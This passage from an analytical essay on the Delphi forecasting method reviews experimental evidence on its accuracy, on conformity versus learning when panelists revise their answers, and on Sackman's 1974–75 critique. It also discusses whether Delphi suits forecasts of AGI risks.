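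The claim that Delphi beats a plain average of first answers is therefore better supported than the claim that it beats meetings. More studies have tested it, and their results agree more often. It is also easier to test, because a panel's first and last answers come from the same people, so differences in ability between groups can't hide a small gain. But the gain is small, and the two studies from the 1980s leave it doubtful that feedback causes it. The advantage over meetings may well be larger. Rowe and Wright judge Delphi groups "substantially more accurate" than traditional groups and only "somewhat more accurate" than statistical ones. Their judgment is reasonable, but it rests on a small set of studies, and a few new experiments could overturn it.

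Delphi has not clearly outperformed other structured methods. Two studies found nominal groups more accurate or better in quality, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference. In a 1979 study by Miner, groups whose leaders had instructions on how to direct a discussion did significantly better than Delphi groups on a measure that multiplied the quality of the answer by the members' acceptance of it. These results are also relevant to the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which also places a discussion before the final estimates. They give little reason to think that a discussion between two private estimates makes the answer worse, or that it works better than a written exchange.

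### From almanac questions to the future of AI

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, "strongly" recommend Delphi to companies that are trying to build AGI, for estimating how likely various dangers are. Their overview of techniques gives four reasons: Delphi helps to combine different viewpoints, is forward-looking, can produce numerical estimates, and lets people take part remotely and anonymously. These are good practical reasons, but they are not evidence that the estimates will be accurate.

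The laboratory evidence on that point comes from a very different task. RAND's students were most accurate when they had about 30 seconds for each question. Dalkey warned that this result did not show how long people should spend on harder estimates, such as the date of a technological event. He thought that RAND's other experiments with short-range predictions showed much the same patterns as the almanac questions, but he wanted better-controlled tests to confirm this. A panelist who estimates the share of Americans over 65 can draw on a rough idea of family sizes and life expectancy, but nobody has comparable experience of AGI. In *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), who are enthusiastic about Delphi, recommend it for nearly any problem "not barred by complexity or ignorance". A question about the long-run effects of AGI may be barred by both.

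The few experiments on forecasts have mixed results. Campbell's Delphi groups did very well, but they were forecasting economic indices a short time ahead. Brockhoff's did worse than meetings. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which Delphi and prediction markets performed equally well on long-term forecasting problems, though this doesn't show that either was good. In an experiment by Parenté and colleagues, further rounds helped only with questions about timing. This may be the most important result for AI panels, which often ask both when a capability will arrive and whether a catastrophe will follow.

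Specialists might gain more from Delphi than students. Riggs asked students to predict the points difference in college football games and found that Delphi improved their forecasts more for a game they knew a lot about than for one they knew little about. This agrees with Jolson and Rossow's finding about panelists who answered questions in their own field. For an event without precedent, it is less clear who counts as a specialist. Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that experts are more useful for judging the current situation than for predicting how it will change.

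Defenders of Delphi can reply that most experiments left out the exchange of reasons, the part most likely to help experts. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, accuracy improved more in groups that received one another's reasons than in groups that received averages or nothing. In a 1974 experiment by Best, adding reasons to the averages also helped. But RAND's trials had shown no gain from exchanging reasons, and in its four-round questionnaire sessions the answers got worse after the second round. Boje and Murnighan also circulated written arguments, and most of their panels' answers deteriorated. Rowe and Wright think the task was too difficult for any kind of feedback to help. They may be right, but forecasting AGI is hardly easier.

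Laboratory meetings are also simpler than real ones, which may favour either Delphi or the meetings. Graefe and Armstrong point out that their students had no bosses in the room, so the meetings lacked the pressure of rank that Delphi is supposed to remove. However, Rowe and Wright suggest that colleagues who care about the outcome and know one another's strengths might make better use of a meeting than strangers do.

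For a panel drawn from several disciplines, the most important limitation of these experiments is that students answering almanac questions mostly know the same things. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do much better when each member has information that the others lack. Their example is choosing a site for a shop, where one expert knows the property market, another the traffic and a third the customers. A panel of chip engineers, economists and lawyers forecasting AI is much closer to this example than to a group of students guessing percentages, so it may have more to gain from feedback. But Graefe and Armstrong offered this idea to explain a disappointing result, and their experiment did not test it.

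## Experiments on why panelists change their answers

Delphi panels usually end a study slightly more accurate and in much closer agreement than they began it. Critics suspect that much of the agreement comes from pressure on dissenters, and in 1974 the RAND psychologist Harold Sackman attributed it to group suggestion. A panel's first and last medians don't show who changed their answers or why, so researchers have followed individual panelists, and some have altered the feedback to see how people would respond.

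*Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright's review of research in social psychology, identifies two pressures towards consensus that remain in a Delphi study. Informational pressure comes from treating other panelists' answers as evidence about the question, and normative pressure comes from wanting to fit in or disliking standing apart. Yielding to normative pressure is conformity. Yielding to informational pressure is harder to classify, because a panelist can learn something true from the others' answers, but a mistaken majority will mislead even someone who weighs the evidence carefully.

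### Invented feedback

Organisers can test how strongly feedback influences a panel by reporting false group answers. Cyphert and Gant (1971), in *The Delphi Technique: A Case Study*, did this while surveying opinions on goals for the School of Education at the University of Virginia. They falsely reported that the group had given a high rating to an item that respondents had first rated below average. Respondents then rated it above average. Cyphert and Gant concluded that organisers could use Delphi to mould opinion as well as collect it.

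Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, ran a similar experiment and tracked what happened afterwards. Their panel, a class of 21 transport planners, rated the importance of nine goals for an imaginary two-mile transport link between a city centre and its suburbs. After each round, the participants saw a bar chart of everyone's ratings and the mean. After the first round, the organisers replaced the chart for one goal (keeping construction and operating costs low) with an invented chart that had a very different mean. They chose this goal because it was important and the class already largely agreed on it, so most participants would find the chart surprising.

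In the second round, some participants moved towards the false mean. The organisers then gave participants the true results of that round, and by the third round the ratings were close to their original levels, though slightly lower. They were still lower in the fourth round, five days later.

Scheibe and her colleagues pointed out that the participants could have ignored the chart or exaggerated their ratings to pull the mean back. Instead they moved towards the ratings on the chart. The researchers thought the return in the third round had the same cause. The second-round chart showed a group closer to the participants' original view, so they could go back to it without expecting to be far from the mean. The participants may also never have changed their minds, and simply went back as soon as it felt safe. Neither explanation involves learning from arguments, since the false chart came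 with no written comments.

The experiment was small, with one class and one altered goal, and no comparison group saw the true chart for that goal. Some ratings would have changed anyway, since on the other goals about 15 percent of the participants whose rating was already the most common one changed it by the next round. Nelson ran a larger experiment in *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements* (1977). He gave two groups of 30 US Air Force officers false statistics on 15 of 30 statements and reported a high degree of success in shifting their answers. With 15 altered statements, the result is less likely to have depended on something peculiar to one of them.

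These experiments show that organisers can move a panel with a number alone, so outsiders have good reason to check the feedback. But panelists who change their answers may not be conforming. Someone who trusts the organisers has good grounds for treating a reported mean as evidence, and can't know that it is invented. If most of a planner's classmates seem to care little about costs, they may have noticed something about the project that he missed. This reasoning is weaker for goals than for facts, because other people's priorities are not obviously a reason to change one's own.

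The class's answers to a questionnaire afterwards are more suggestive. Participants who gave the most common rating more often in the third round were less likely to say they had learned ideas from the feedback, and were less satisfied with the results. People who had moved because the group taught them something should have reported the opposite. Scheibe and her colleagues worried that anonymity might itself encourage people to give in "only on paper" while keeping their original views. However, they tested many pairs of variables on 21 people, so a few correlations would probably have appeared by chance, and they admitted they could not tell cause from effect.

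### The pull of a majority

In *An Evaluation of Delphi*, Woudenberg (1991) reviewed quantitative Delphi studies and found no evidence that panels reach consensus by sharing information. The existing data suggested to him that consensus comes mainly from pressure to conform, which the statistical summary transmits to the panel.

His first finding is easier to defend than the second. Conformity would explain why panels converge strongly while their accuracy hardly improves, but the same thing would happen if panelists reasoned soundly about the value of other people's estimates and all moved equally towards the mean. We therefore can't tell from a small gain in the group's accuracy which motive was at work.

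The timing of the changes is better evidence for Woudenberg's view. In *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-Face Discussion* (1975), Brockhoff reports on panels of banking experts that went through five rounds. The spread of their answers almost always shrank between the first round and the fifth, but the panels had usually produced their best results by the third. If convergence were a by-product of learning, it should slow down when accuracy stops improving, but these experts kept converging after further rounds had apparently stopped making them more accurate.

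A more direct method is to compare how panelists respond when the majority is right and when it is wrong. In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that majorities strongly influenced minorities even when the majority's answer was incorrect, though correct majorities had more influence. If panelists were only conforming, the influence would be the same in both cases. The difference suggests that they also used some knowledge of their own, perhaps because a correct answer reminded them of something or looked more plausible once they saw it. But panelists who relied mainly on such knowledge would not often follow a wrong majority.

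Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) asked the same question about forecasts in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts or does it simply induce consensus amongst judgmental forecasters?* They too found that majority opinion was the strongest influence on changes of opinion.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory experiment with multiple-choice questions, some factual and some logical. Participants saw only a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the experimenters rewarded them for admitting ignorance, which should have reduced blind guessing. Social influence was still substantial. The logical questions are useful because participants can check a proposed answer by reasoning, whereas on a factual question they can only rely on their memory or the group.

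In a meeting, members may also follow whoever sounds most certain. Some organisers let panelists see one another's confidence ratings, hoping that the better-informed will then have more influence. Bolger and Wright warn that confidence may signal status when it isn't a valid sign of expertise. Scheibe and her colleagues measured several forms of confidence before their study began, including experience in the field and how participants ranked themselves as planners. They expected confident people to resist the group, but described their evidence for this as "sketchy". The one clear link was that participants changed their answers more in the second round if they thought their ideas matched those of the class. These participants may have been surprised to find that the class disagreed with them.

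Personality may also affect how often panelists change their answers. Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975), in *Propensity to Change Responses in a Delphi Round as a Function of Dogmatism*, gave 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, a test of dogmatic thinking and then used them as a Delphi panel. Students in the top 27 percent on the test changed significantly more answers than those in the bottom 27 percent in both the second and third rounds. Mulgrave and Ducanis had expected the dogmatic students to change fewer. They suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority and that these students treated the median as one because they had no other. In the second round, the dogmatic students changed less on subjects they knew, such as class sizes and teachers' salaries, than on unfamiliar ones, such as the number of American farms.

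That explanation is a guess, because the two researchers did not vary how authoritative the median seemed. If it is right, it counts against the theory that panelists who keep their answers are the knowledgeable ones. Some panelists would be changing their answers because of their temperament, and organisers could not tell them from those who had realised they knew too little.

### Feedback of numbers and feedback of reasons

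If panelists learn from feedback, more informative feedback should lead to better changes. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested two variations on 20 general-knowledge questions. In one, respondents learned the percentile of their own answers, much as Dalkey had proposed to weaken the pull of the median. This gave no improvement over the usual median and quartiles. In the other, the organisers added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles. Accuracy rose significantly and respondents changed more of their answers, evidently because they were willing to learn from informative feedback.

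The reasons panelists write for one another are less reliable than facts from a reference book, and they seem to affect answers differently. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright asked people to forecast economic and political events and varied the feedback they received between rounds. Those who received reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts than those who received statistics or no feedback, but the changes they made tended to be improvements. Organisers who judge feedback by how quickly it narrows the spread of answers would therefore choose statistics, even though statistics improved the forecasts less.

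Reasons probably slow panelists down because they have to judge each one separately. If panelists read that the median is 2035, they know which way to move their estimates and how far. But if they read that a new battery design has failed its durability tests, they have to decide whether this is true, whether it matters and whether their first estimates already accounted for it. Many such arguments will turn out to be familiar or weak, and panelists will then rightly keep their estimates.

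Scheibe and her colleagues intended to use both kinds of feedback. They asked participants whose ratings were far from the mean to explain them briefly, and they returned the edited comments. But the first three rounds took place in one two-hour class, and the pace discouraged people from writing, so most of the feedback was bar charts. The researchers cited another study by Skutsch, which showed that the form of feedback influences how consensus develops, and they thought that figures alone might force an irrational and perhaps temporary consensus.

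Asking only outliers for reasons makes disagreeing more work. If a questionnaire has 40 items and one panelist expects regulation to delay nearly every technology on it, her dates may fall outside the interquartile range on 25 of them. At four minutes per explanation, she would have 100 minutes of extra writing, while a panelist near the median would have none. She could avoid this work by moving each date a few years, just far enough to fall inside the range. Her new dates would look the same as if the group had persuaded her.

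Asking only outliers for their reasons also limits what the outliers can learn. The majority reads their arguments, while they see only a median and a range. When outliers move towards the centre, they can't be responding to the majority's reasons, because nobody has collected them. Rowe and Wright recommend asking every panelist for a rationale, which shares the work more evenly and gives the minority something to examine. This takes more time, and panelists who agree with the majority may have little to write beyond "the trend will continue". Even a reply like that is useful, because it shows the minority that some of the majority gave their answers little thought.

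Panelists' own accounts suggest that seeing other people's scores can sometimes make them think. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) investigated why participants changed their scores in surveys for choosing the outcomes that medical researchers should measure. Two important drivers were having time to reflect and "vicarious thinking", which was encouraged by seeing other participants' scores. For example, a surgeon who sees that patients rate being able to eat normally as important may consider the question from their side for the first time. The surgeon would then have learned from the scores alone, without reading any arguments from patients. However, people don't always know why they changed an answer, and few will say that they simply gave in.

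### Panelists who leave

Panels can also reach agreement by losing members. Bardecki (1984), in *Participants' Response to the Delphi Method*, reported that respondents with more extreme views were more likely to drop out than those with moderate ones. They have reason to leave, since they may have more explanations to write and they see in each round that the group has not accepted their view.

The effect on the summary figures can be large. In the invented example below, 11 panelists estimate the percentage chance that a technology will be in common use within ten years.

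| | Answers (percent) | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60, 70, 80 | 15 | 10–60 |
| Second round, if the four highest leave | 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20 | 10 | 5–15 |
| Second round, if the four highest stay and come down | 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 | 10 | 5–15 |

If the four dissenting panelists leave, the interquartile range shrinks from 50 points to ten even though nobody has changed an answer. The result is the same as if all four had adopted the majority's view, so a reader who sees only the medians and ranges can't tell which happened.

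Organisers can separate the effect of dropout from changes of opinion by recalculating the first-round median and range for only the people who also answered the last round. In the example, the seven who stayed already had a median of 10 and a range of 5 to 15 in the first round, so dropout accounts for the whole change. The number of dropouts is less helpful, because a panel that loses a third of its members at random will keep roughly the same spread, while one that loses only its four most extreme members may appear to reach consensus.

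On a mixed panel, the people who leave may come mainly from one discipline. If lawyers find a questionnaire about engineering badly worded and stop replying, the final median will reflect only the engineers' answers, though the report may still describe the panel as interdisciplinary. Organisers should publish the response rate for each discipline in each round, along with the first answers of those who left.

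### When moving is the right response

Defenders of Delphi can accept much of this evidence and still deny that panelists are doing anything wrong. A panelist who discovers that ten competent people disagree has learned something, even without hearing their reasons. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) explain that people who give others' estimates as much weight as their own should become more accurate, provided the estimates have little shared bias.

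How far a panelist should move depends on how good the two sources are. Suppose that the panelist's own answer has no bias and a variance of σ², and that the average of the other answers has a variance of v and a bias of b. If the errors are independent, the panelist minimises the expected squared error by moving this fraction of the way to the others' average:

w = σ² / (σ² + v + b²)

The table applies this to a date estimate. The ten other panelists have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of ten years, so v is 10.

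| Case | Standard deviation of own error (years) | Bias of the others (years) | Best fraction to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary panelist, unbiased group | 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| A specialist, unbiased group | 4 | 0 | 0.62 |
| An ordinary panelist, biased group | 10 | 15 | 0.30 |

In the first case the panelist should move more than nine-tenths of the way to the others' average, and even the specialist should move more than halfway. If everyone on a panel of equals reasoned like this, their answers would almost coincide after one round of feedback. Rapid convergence can therefore reflect good judgment, although it would do little to improve the group's mean. Panelists tend to move less than this. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's. When the group has no shared bias, panelists' usual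 mistake may be moving too little.

The third case is the dangerous one for a mixed panel. An economist facing a majority of engineers should move less than a third of the way if the engineers share a bias of 15 years, but she can't tell from the median whether the bias is 15 years or zero. She needs to know what the engineers assumed. If their rationales never mention permits or finance, she has some idea of how large the bias is and can decide to keep her original date.

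Anonymity is another argument for Delphi. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) had people compare the lengths of lines after hearing or seeing wrong answers from others. Participants made fewer errors in the group's direction when they answered anonymously from behind partitions than when they sat face to face, but they still made some, even though the task was easy. A Delphi questionnaire probably also reduces the fear of looking foolish without making panelists indifferent to the majority. This is an advantage over a meeting, but not over a statistical group, whose members never see the majority's answer.

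### How to tell learning from conformity

Researchers would need each panelist's discipline and individual answers from every round, on questions whose true answers they can find out. They could then compare shifts of the same size towards correct and incorrect majorities, as in the experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl. This comparison still wouldn't separate informational from normative pressure, because a sensible person may follow a wrong majority believing it is right.

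To separate the median's influence as evidence from the pressure to fit in, experimenters could show everyone the same median but tell half the participants that it came from their own panel and half that it came from another panel of equal competence, whose members would never see their replies. The median would be equally good evidence for both halves, but only the first would feel any pressure to fit in. If the first half moved further towards the median, the extra movement would measure conformity. Bolger and colleagues draw on research into judge-adviser systems, in which a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and may then revise. This set-up lets experimenters control exactly what each person sees, which is hard with a live panel.

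Another test is to ask panelists the same question again, privately, some weeks after the last round and without showing them the group figures. Panelists who learned something should keep their new answers, while those who went along with the group without being persuaded should drift back towards their old ones. In the transport class, most of the shift had disappeared by the third round, but the participants had seen a new chart in the meantime, so that result can't serve as such a test.

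The wording also has to stay the same between rounds. Jillson reports in *The National Drug-Abuse Policy Delphi* (1975) that support for legalising marijuana fell from 42 percent of respondents in the first round to 32 percent in the second. The second questionnaire also contained a new item on decriminalising personal use, which 81 percent supported. Some respondents may have moved to an option they had wanted from the start, rather than changed their minds because of the feedback.

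Organisers of real panels cannot deceive their panelists, but they can run each discipline separately before bringing the groups together. *A Delphi Evaluation of Agreement between Organizations* (Jones, 1975) describes a similar US Air Force exercise from the 1970s. In separate three-round studies, 61 experts from four Air Force organisations judged 30 proposed systems, so that the organisers could see where the organisations differed. If engineers and economists each converge on their own date, and the gap closes only after each group sees the other's median, the organisers can search the rationales written in that round for an argument that might explain the change.

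## The dispute of 1974 and 1975 over Delphi's scientific standing

Organisers had published hundreds of Delphi studies by the early 1970s, but few people had examined the method critically. In April 1974 RAND itself published a long attack on it, prepared for the US Air Force. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) advised governments, companies and other institutions to stop using the method until experiments had shown that its principles were sound. Some defenders replied that Delphi was more accurate than he acknowledged, and others that it should not be judged on accuracy.

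### A critique from inside RAND

Barry Boehm instigated the project at RAND because he thought an evaluation was long overdue. Sackman examined about 150 of several hundred studies, many of which were proprietary. He concentrated on Delphi's principles and judged its applications from examples. As he read, he collected about 200 criticisms, which he grouped under ten questions. Colleagues debated the draft in two "adversary" seminars, and Peter Weiner, who oversaw the final stage, insisted on more balance.

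The published conclusions were still severe. Sackman had considered recommending higher standards, but decided that Delphi's assumptions were too unscientific to repair. He accepted it only as an informal way of exploring a subject. Yet he conceded that he had "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable and invalid, since he had not surveyed the applications comprehensively. He thought users should stop because nobody had shown that the method worked, which puts the burden of proof on its supporters.

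The following year, Sackman (1975) turned the report into a book, *Delphi Critique*. He had written in the report that laymen and experts gave indistinguishable results in "many" cases, and in the book he changed "many" to "most".

The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* printed several replies in 1975. The journal was hardly neutral, since its senior editor, Harold Linstone, published the Delphi handbook with Turoff that year. Joseph Coates's *In Defense of Delphi* argued that Sackman had missed the point, because people use Delphi to seek considered judgment, not scientific knowledge. Peter Goldschmidt, in *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?*, agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but thought Sackman had mistaken the faults of particular studies for faults of the method. A third respondent, D. Sam Scheele, had contributed a chapter to the handbook.

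Helmer replied in 1977. According to *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978), Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" and thought it rested almost entirely on misconception. He accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified but rejected Sackman's completely. Twiss thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but deserved a hearing because publication by RAND had given them some credence, although Sackman had accused Delphi's users of the same reliance on a respected name.

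### Professional standards

Sackman compared Delphi with the standards for educational and psychological tests that the American Psychological Association and two other bodies had issued in 1966. The standards required test publishers to report how precise the scores were, whom they had tested, and whether the results were repeatable and agreed with evidence from outside the test. Delphi organisers seldom did any of this. They printed medians and interquartile ranges without standard errors, which would have shown how much a median might change with a different panel. Sackman also found no study that anyone had repeated later with a new panel to see whether the forecasts were stable.

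He expected defenders to reply that Delphi is a tool, and that nobody runs an experiment each time they use a ruler. But a ruler measures the same thing in the same way every time, whereas a questionnaire is only known to work under the conditions in which it was tested. Delphi organisers usually wrote new questions for each study and tested them very little.

Sackman's own statistics fell short of the standards he was defending. He cited a study in which two groups of experts separately answered the same 55 questions. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Joseph Martino, a forecaster who favoured Delphi, had called this highly consistent. Sackman doubled the figure and concluded that the true median could lie anywhere within seven years of the one obtained. However, a difference between two medians contains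 the errors of both. If the groups were equally reliable, each median had a standard error of 3.54/√2, or 2.5 years, so the margin was about five years either way. Five years is still a lot for an event expected within 20, so Sackman was right that Martino's praise was too generous.

Sackman also claimed that a test cannot correlate more strongly with an outside criterion than it does with itself. The maximum is actually the square root of the test's reliability. Dalkey had reported reliabilities of about 0.4 to 0.6 for some of his results, which would allow a correlation with the right answers of up to 0.63 to 0.77. Sackman's rule would have limited it to 0.4 to 0.6, making Delphi look worse than Dalkey's figures justify.

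On sampling, Sackman wanted organisers to draw panelists from a defined population by a stated procedure. Pollsters need such a sample because they want to know what the population thinks. A forecasting panel doesn't have to be representative, because its purpose is to predict what will happen, and six people who between them understand batteries, power grids and finance may do that better than 600 engineers chosen at random. But its organisers do have to say how they chose it, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether the panel has a stake in the answer.

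In one of Sackman's cases, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little was using Delphi to help the US government set a safe level of exposure to asbestos fibres. According to a magazine article that a RAND colleague sent Sackman, only one member of the health panel, Dr Selikoff, had neither been a paid consultant to the asbestos industry nor accepted its money for his research on the disease. Selikoff asked why anyone was guessing at the biological effects when studies of asbestos workers' deaths had already shown them. Goldschmidt would rightly have blamed these faults on the people who commissioned and ran the study, and the same panel would probably have been just as biased in a meeting. But reporting a median from an "expert health panel" makes the bias harder to see, particularly if the organisers don't publish the members' connections.

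### Whether experts do better than laymen

Delphi's founders had a philosophical argument for using experts. As OBrien describes it, Helmer and Rescher held that the social sciences have few exact laws and rely on generalisations with many exceptions. Experts have a lot of unspoken background knowledge, which helps them judge when a generalisation applies. This is a good reason to expect experts to forecast better than other people, but it doesn't show that they do.

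Sackman thought the evidence pointed the other way. For several years he had asked his graduate students to put the technical events from a well-known 1964 RAND forecasting study in order. Their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the experts' ranking. He acknowledged that this was an informal classroom exercise and that the students had the advantage of answering about six years later. The comparison also measures only order, so a student who dated every event 20 years later than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

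Other comparisons were more formal. At Bell Canada, Bedford gave a two-round Delphi questionnaire on communication services in the home to 26 experts and 25 housewives, and found very few differences between the two groups. The housewives, however, may have known more than some of the experts about what a household would use. In a study by Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, which preceded Delphi and influenced it, 26 people made predictions about social and technological events. The better-informed half were right 56 percent of the time and the less informed half 50 percent. In Campbell's experiment, two seminar groups made economic forecasts. The more experienced group was more accurate 20 times and the less experienced group ten times, with two ties.

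Sackman considered the last two results marginal at best, but both favour the better-informed group, and small studies often miss real differences. He was similarly critical of economists' forecasts. Eight sets of expert forecasts of America's national product had an average error of $10 billion, compared with $12 billion for forecasts that repeated the previous year's increase. He called these errors effectively the same, though the experts' error was a sixth smaller.

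OBrien reviewed more comparisons and found one clear exception to Sackman's pattern. In a 1976 field experiment by Nutt, groups of health-planning experts produced much better plans than groups of consumers. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable. The studies that found no difference were often about values or social change. Welty, for example, repeated a study of how technology would affect American values, replacing the original 58 experts first with 192 engineering students and then with 43 sociology students. Neither group's answers differed significantly from the experts'. Technical training unsurprisingly gives little advantage on such a question, and we can infer little from the result about forecasts of chip production.

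Sackman's best evidence for mixed panels concerned differences among the experts. Derian and Morize had used factor analysis to look for groups with similar patterns of answers on a Delphi panel judging medical research projects, and they found clusters of panelists with consistent views. They thought a decision-maker considering an artificial heart project would want to know how research specialists, clinicians and surgeons differed, and that the overall average concealed this. Sackman complained that organisers assumed the whole panel was better than any part of it. He was right, and this criticism is more useful than his claim that experts are no better than laymen. Organisers could also address it easily by reporting each profession's answers separately, without changing the questionnaire.

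### Vague questions and quick answers

Sackman compared Delphi questions to the inkblots that psychologists used in personality tests, because people could see almost anything in them. As an extreme example, he invented a question about when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. A panelist thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, one thinking of television the 1950s, and one thinking of home computer services throughout the industrial world the twenty-first century. In a real study of home information services, first-round estimates of the average value of one kind of transaction ranged from one cent to $100.

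Experts had little time to sort out such ambiguities. Sackman was himself a panelist in a Bell Canada study whose organisers said its 207 questions should take no more than an hour. He took 65 minutes, or 19 seconds a question, which may be too little time for an expert even to work out what a forecasting question means. He told the organisers he had no confidence in his answers.

Most of this is bad practice that organisers can correct by defining terms, asking fewer questions and giving everyone the same facts about the present. An experiment from the 1930s that Sackman cited against Delphi shows how much sharing those facts could help. In it, McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the American Communist Party.

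| Information given beforehand | Middle half of the predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct figures for recent years | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Figures five times too high | 160,000 to 180,000 |

The party had 35,100 members the year before. Sackman took the third row as proof that people will cluster around any figure they receive, but the second row shows that accurate figures turned wild guesses into sensible predictions. Organisers who supply checked figures therefore help their panel.

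Part of the charge applies to the method. A question about society 40 years ahead depends on too many conditions to state in a single sentence. Sackman suggested that one such question might need a whole questionnaire. A Delphi study could include a questionnaire of that kind, but it would cover far fewer subjects and lose much of the speed and low cost that attracted its users.

### The missing test against events

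Sackman considered it a basic failure that Delphi organisers published dates and probabilities without testing whether earlier ones had been right. He did not accept Dalkey's almanac experiments as a substitute, because estimating a known figure has little in common with predicting a complex event. He was also dissatisfied with Martino's plan to compare old forecasts with outcomes, because a panel would decide whether each event had happened, so opinion would be used to validate opinion. He mentioned one failed forecast that could be judged without a panel, from 1952, when Helmer asked seven people to predict the presidential election. After four rounds they converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

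Sackman's complaint about the lack of testing was fair, but it did not support everything he concluded from it. He argued that nobody could measure the accuracy of most Delphi forecasts, because the questions were too vague to have a right answer. If so, nobody could know that other techniques would do better either. Yet Sackman recommended replacing Delphi with "demonstrably superior" questionnaire techniques. He had explicitly left out any comparison with other forecasting methods, and a well-designed questionnaire may record opinions about the future precisely without making them more accurate.

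Sackman also treated the experiments that did measure accuracy unevenly. He pointed out that Dalkey's result, in which anonymous groups tended to beat meetings, was not statistically significant. But he reported that Delphi had "performed very poorly" in Farquhar's experiment, where meetings gave better estimates of the work needed to write software. OBrien notes that Farquhar's difference wasn't statistically significant either.

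Helmer still claimed in 1977 that Delphi had done slightly better than other procedures in experiments. OBrien found only mixed support for this. In a 1972 study by Holland, Delphi groups had given more accurate estimates than committees or people who answered an ordinary questionnaire, but other studies favoured other methods. OBrien concluded, reasonably for 1978, that the method was still unproven after 25 years. The experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed two decades later gave Helmer's claim better support, at least when Delphi was compared with a plain average of first answers. They gave little support to Sackman's demand that institutions abandon the method.

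### Agreement, anonymity and opposition

Sackman argued that a Delphi panel's consensus was "specious" because the organisers show panelists what amounts to the correct answer and then invite them to move towards it. He mainly compared this to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people estimated how far a point of light moved in a completely dark room. The light was fixed but seemed to drift. People gave quite different estimates when they were alone, but settled on a common figure within a few sessions once they heard one another's. Sackman thought it striking that Delphi panels also converged in three or four rounds.

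The similar timing is weak evidence. The light in Sherif's experiment didn't move, so no participant knew anything that could have corrected the others. Delphi panelists may know a good deal, and later experiments found that correct majorities attract more people than incorrect ones, which suggestion alone can't explain. The analogy is better for questions about the distant future, where panelists may have almost nothing to go on except the median.

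A second part of the argument, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that only the first-round answers are independent. Better practice can't change this, because panellists receive feedback on each other's answers before every later round. Organisers can, however, publish the first-round answers beside the final ones. Sackman found that most didn't.

Kim Quaile Hill and Jib Fowles reached a related conclusion on narrower grounds in *The Methodological Worth of the Delphi Forecasting Technique*, which the journal published in 1975 with the replies to Sackman. They examined Delphi as a forecasting technique and thought the main threat to the validity of its forecasts was the pressure on panelists to converge. Their criticism is harder to answer than Sackman's. Goldschmidt's distinction between a method and its misuse doesn't resolve it, because feedback creates this pressure even in a well-run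 study. Coates's defence doesn't address it either, because the criticism applies only to studies that claim to forecast.

Sackman argued that anonymity lets everyone involved in a Delphi study pass responsibility for the forecast to someone else. The organisers can say they only reported the experts' opinions, each panelist can blame the others, and the people who use the forecast can say they took the best advice available. He thought this attracted busy experts, who could influence policy without defending what they said. But Delphi doesn't require the panel's membership to stay secret. Organisers can keep panelists anonymous to one another during the study and still publish their names, backgrounds and interests at the end. They can also publish every answer under a code.

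Anonymity may also matter less than either side supposed. O'Brien found 19 studies that compared signed with unsigned questionnaires. In 13, the answers did not differ, and most of the researchers who found differences thought they had little practical importance. These were mostly ordinary surveys in which nobody saw anyone else's answers, so they can't settle whether anonymity protects a panelist who disagrees with a visible majority.

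Sackman's last major charge was that Delphi discourages opposition on new, poorly understood subjects, where it is most needed. Organisers wanted a narrow spread of answers, asked only the outliers to justify themselves and filtered the arguments. He preferred direct confrontation between opposing positions. But Turoff had already proposed the policy Delphi for setting out disagreements, and Bedford had developed SPRITE, a procedure in which contrasting groups answered one another's arguments and received no statistical feedback. Sackman praised this work but classed SPRITE as "non-conventional", so he did not count its merits in Delphi's favour. His charge is correct for studies whose organisers treat agreement as success, but it doesn't show that written, anonymous exchanges have to be run that way.

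He blamed many of these faults on Delphi's isolation from psychology. Delphi studies were almost absent from *Psychological Abstracts*, the main index of psychological research, and he thought the organisers had avoided questionnaire specialists, who would have made the work slower and more expensive. This is plausible, since Dayé places Delphi's early development in operations research and the policy sciences. Its developers had learned to value judgment where formal models were inadequate, but this did not give them expertise in testing questionnaires.

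### Delphi as a way of communicating

Linstone and Turoff instead defined Delphi broadly, as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal effectively with a complex problem. Forecasting was one use among many. Organisers could also use Delphi to reconstruct poorly documented events, plan a university campus or set out the arguments for and against a policy. The editors considered the method "more of an art than a science" and resisted defining it more exactly because they believed progress stops once a thing can be fully defined.

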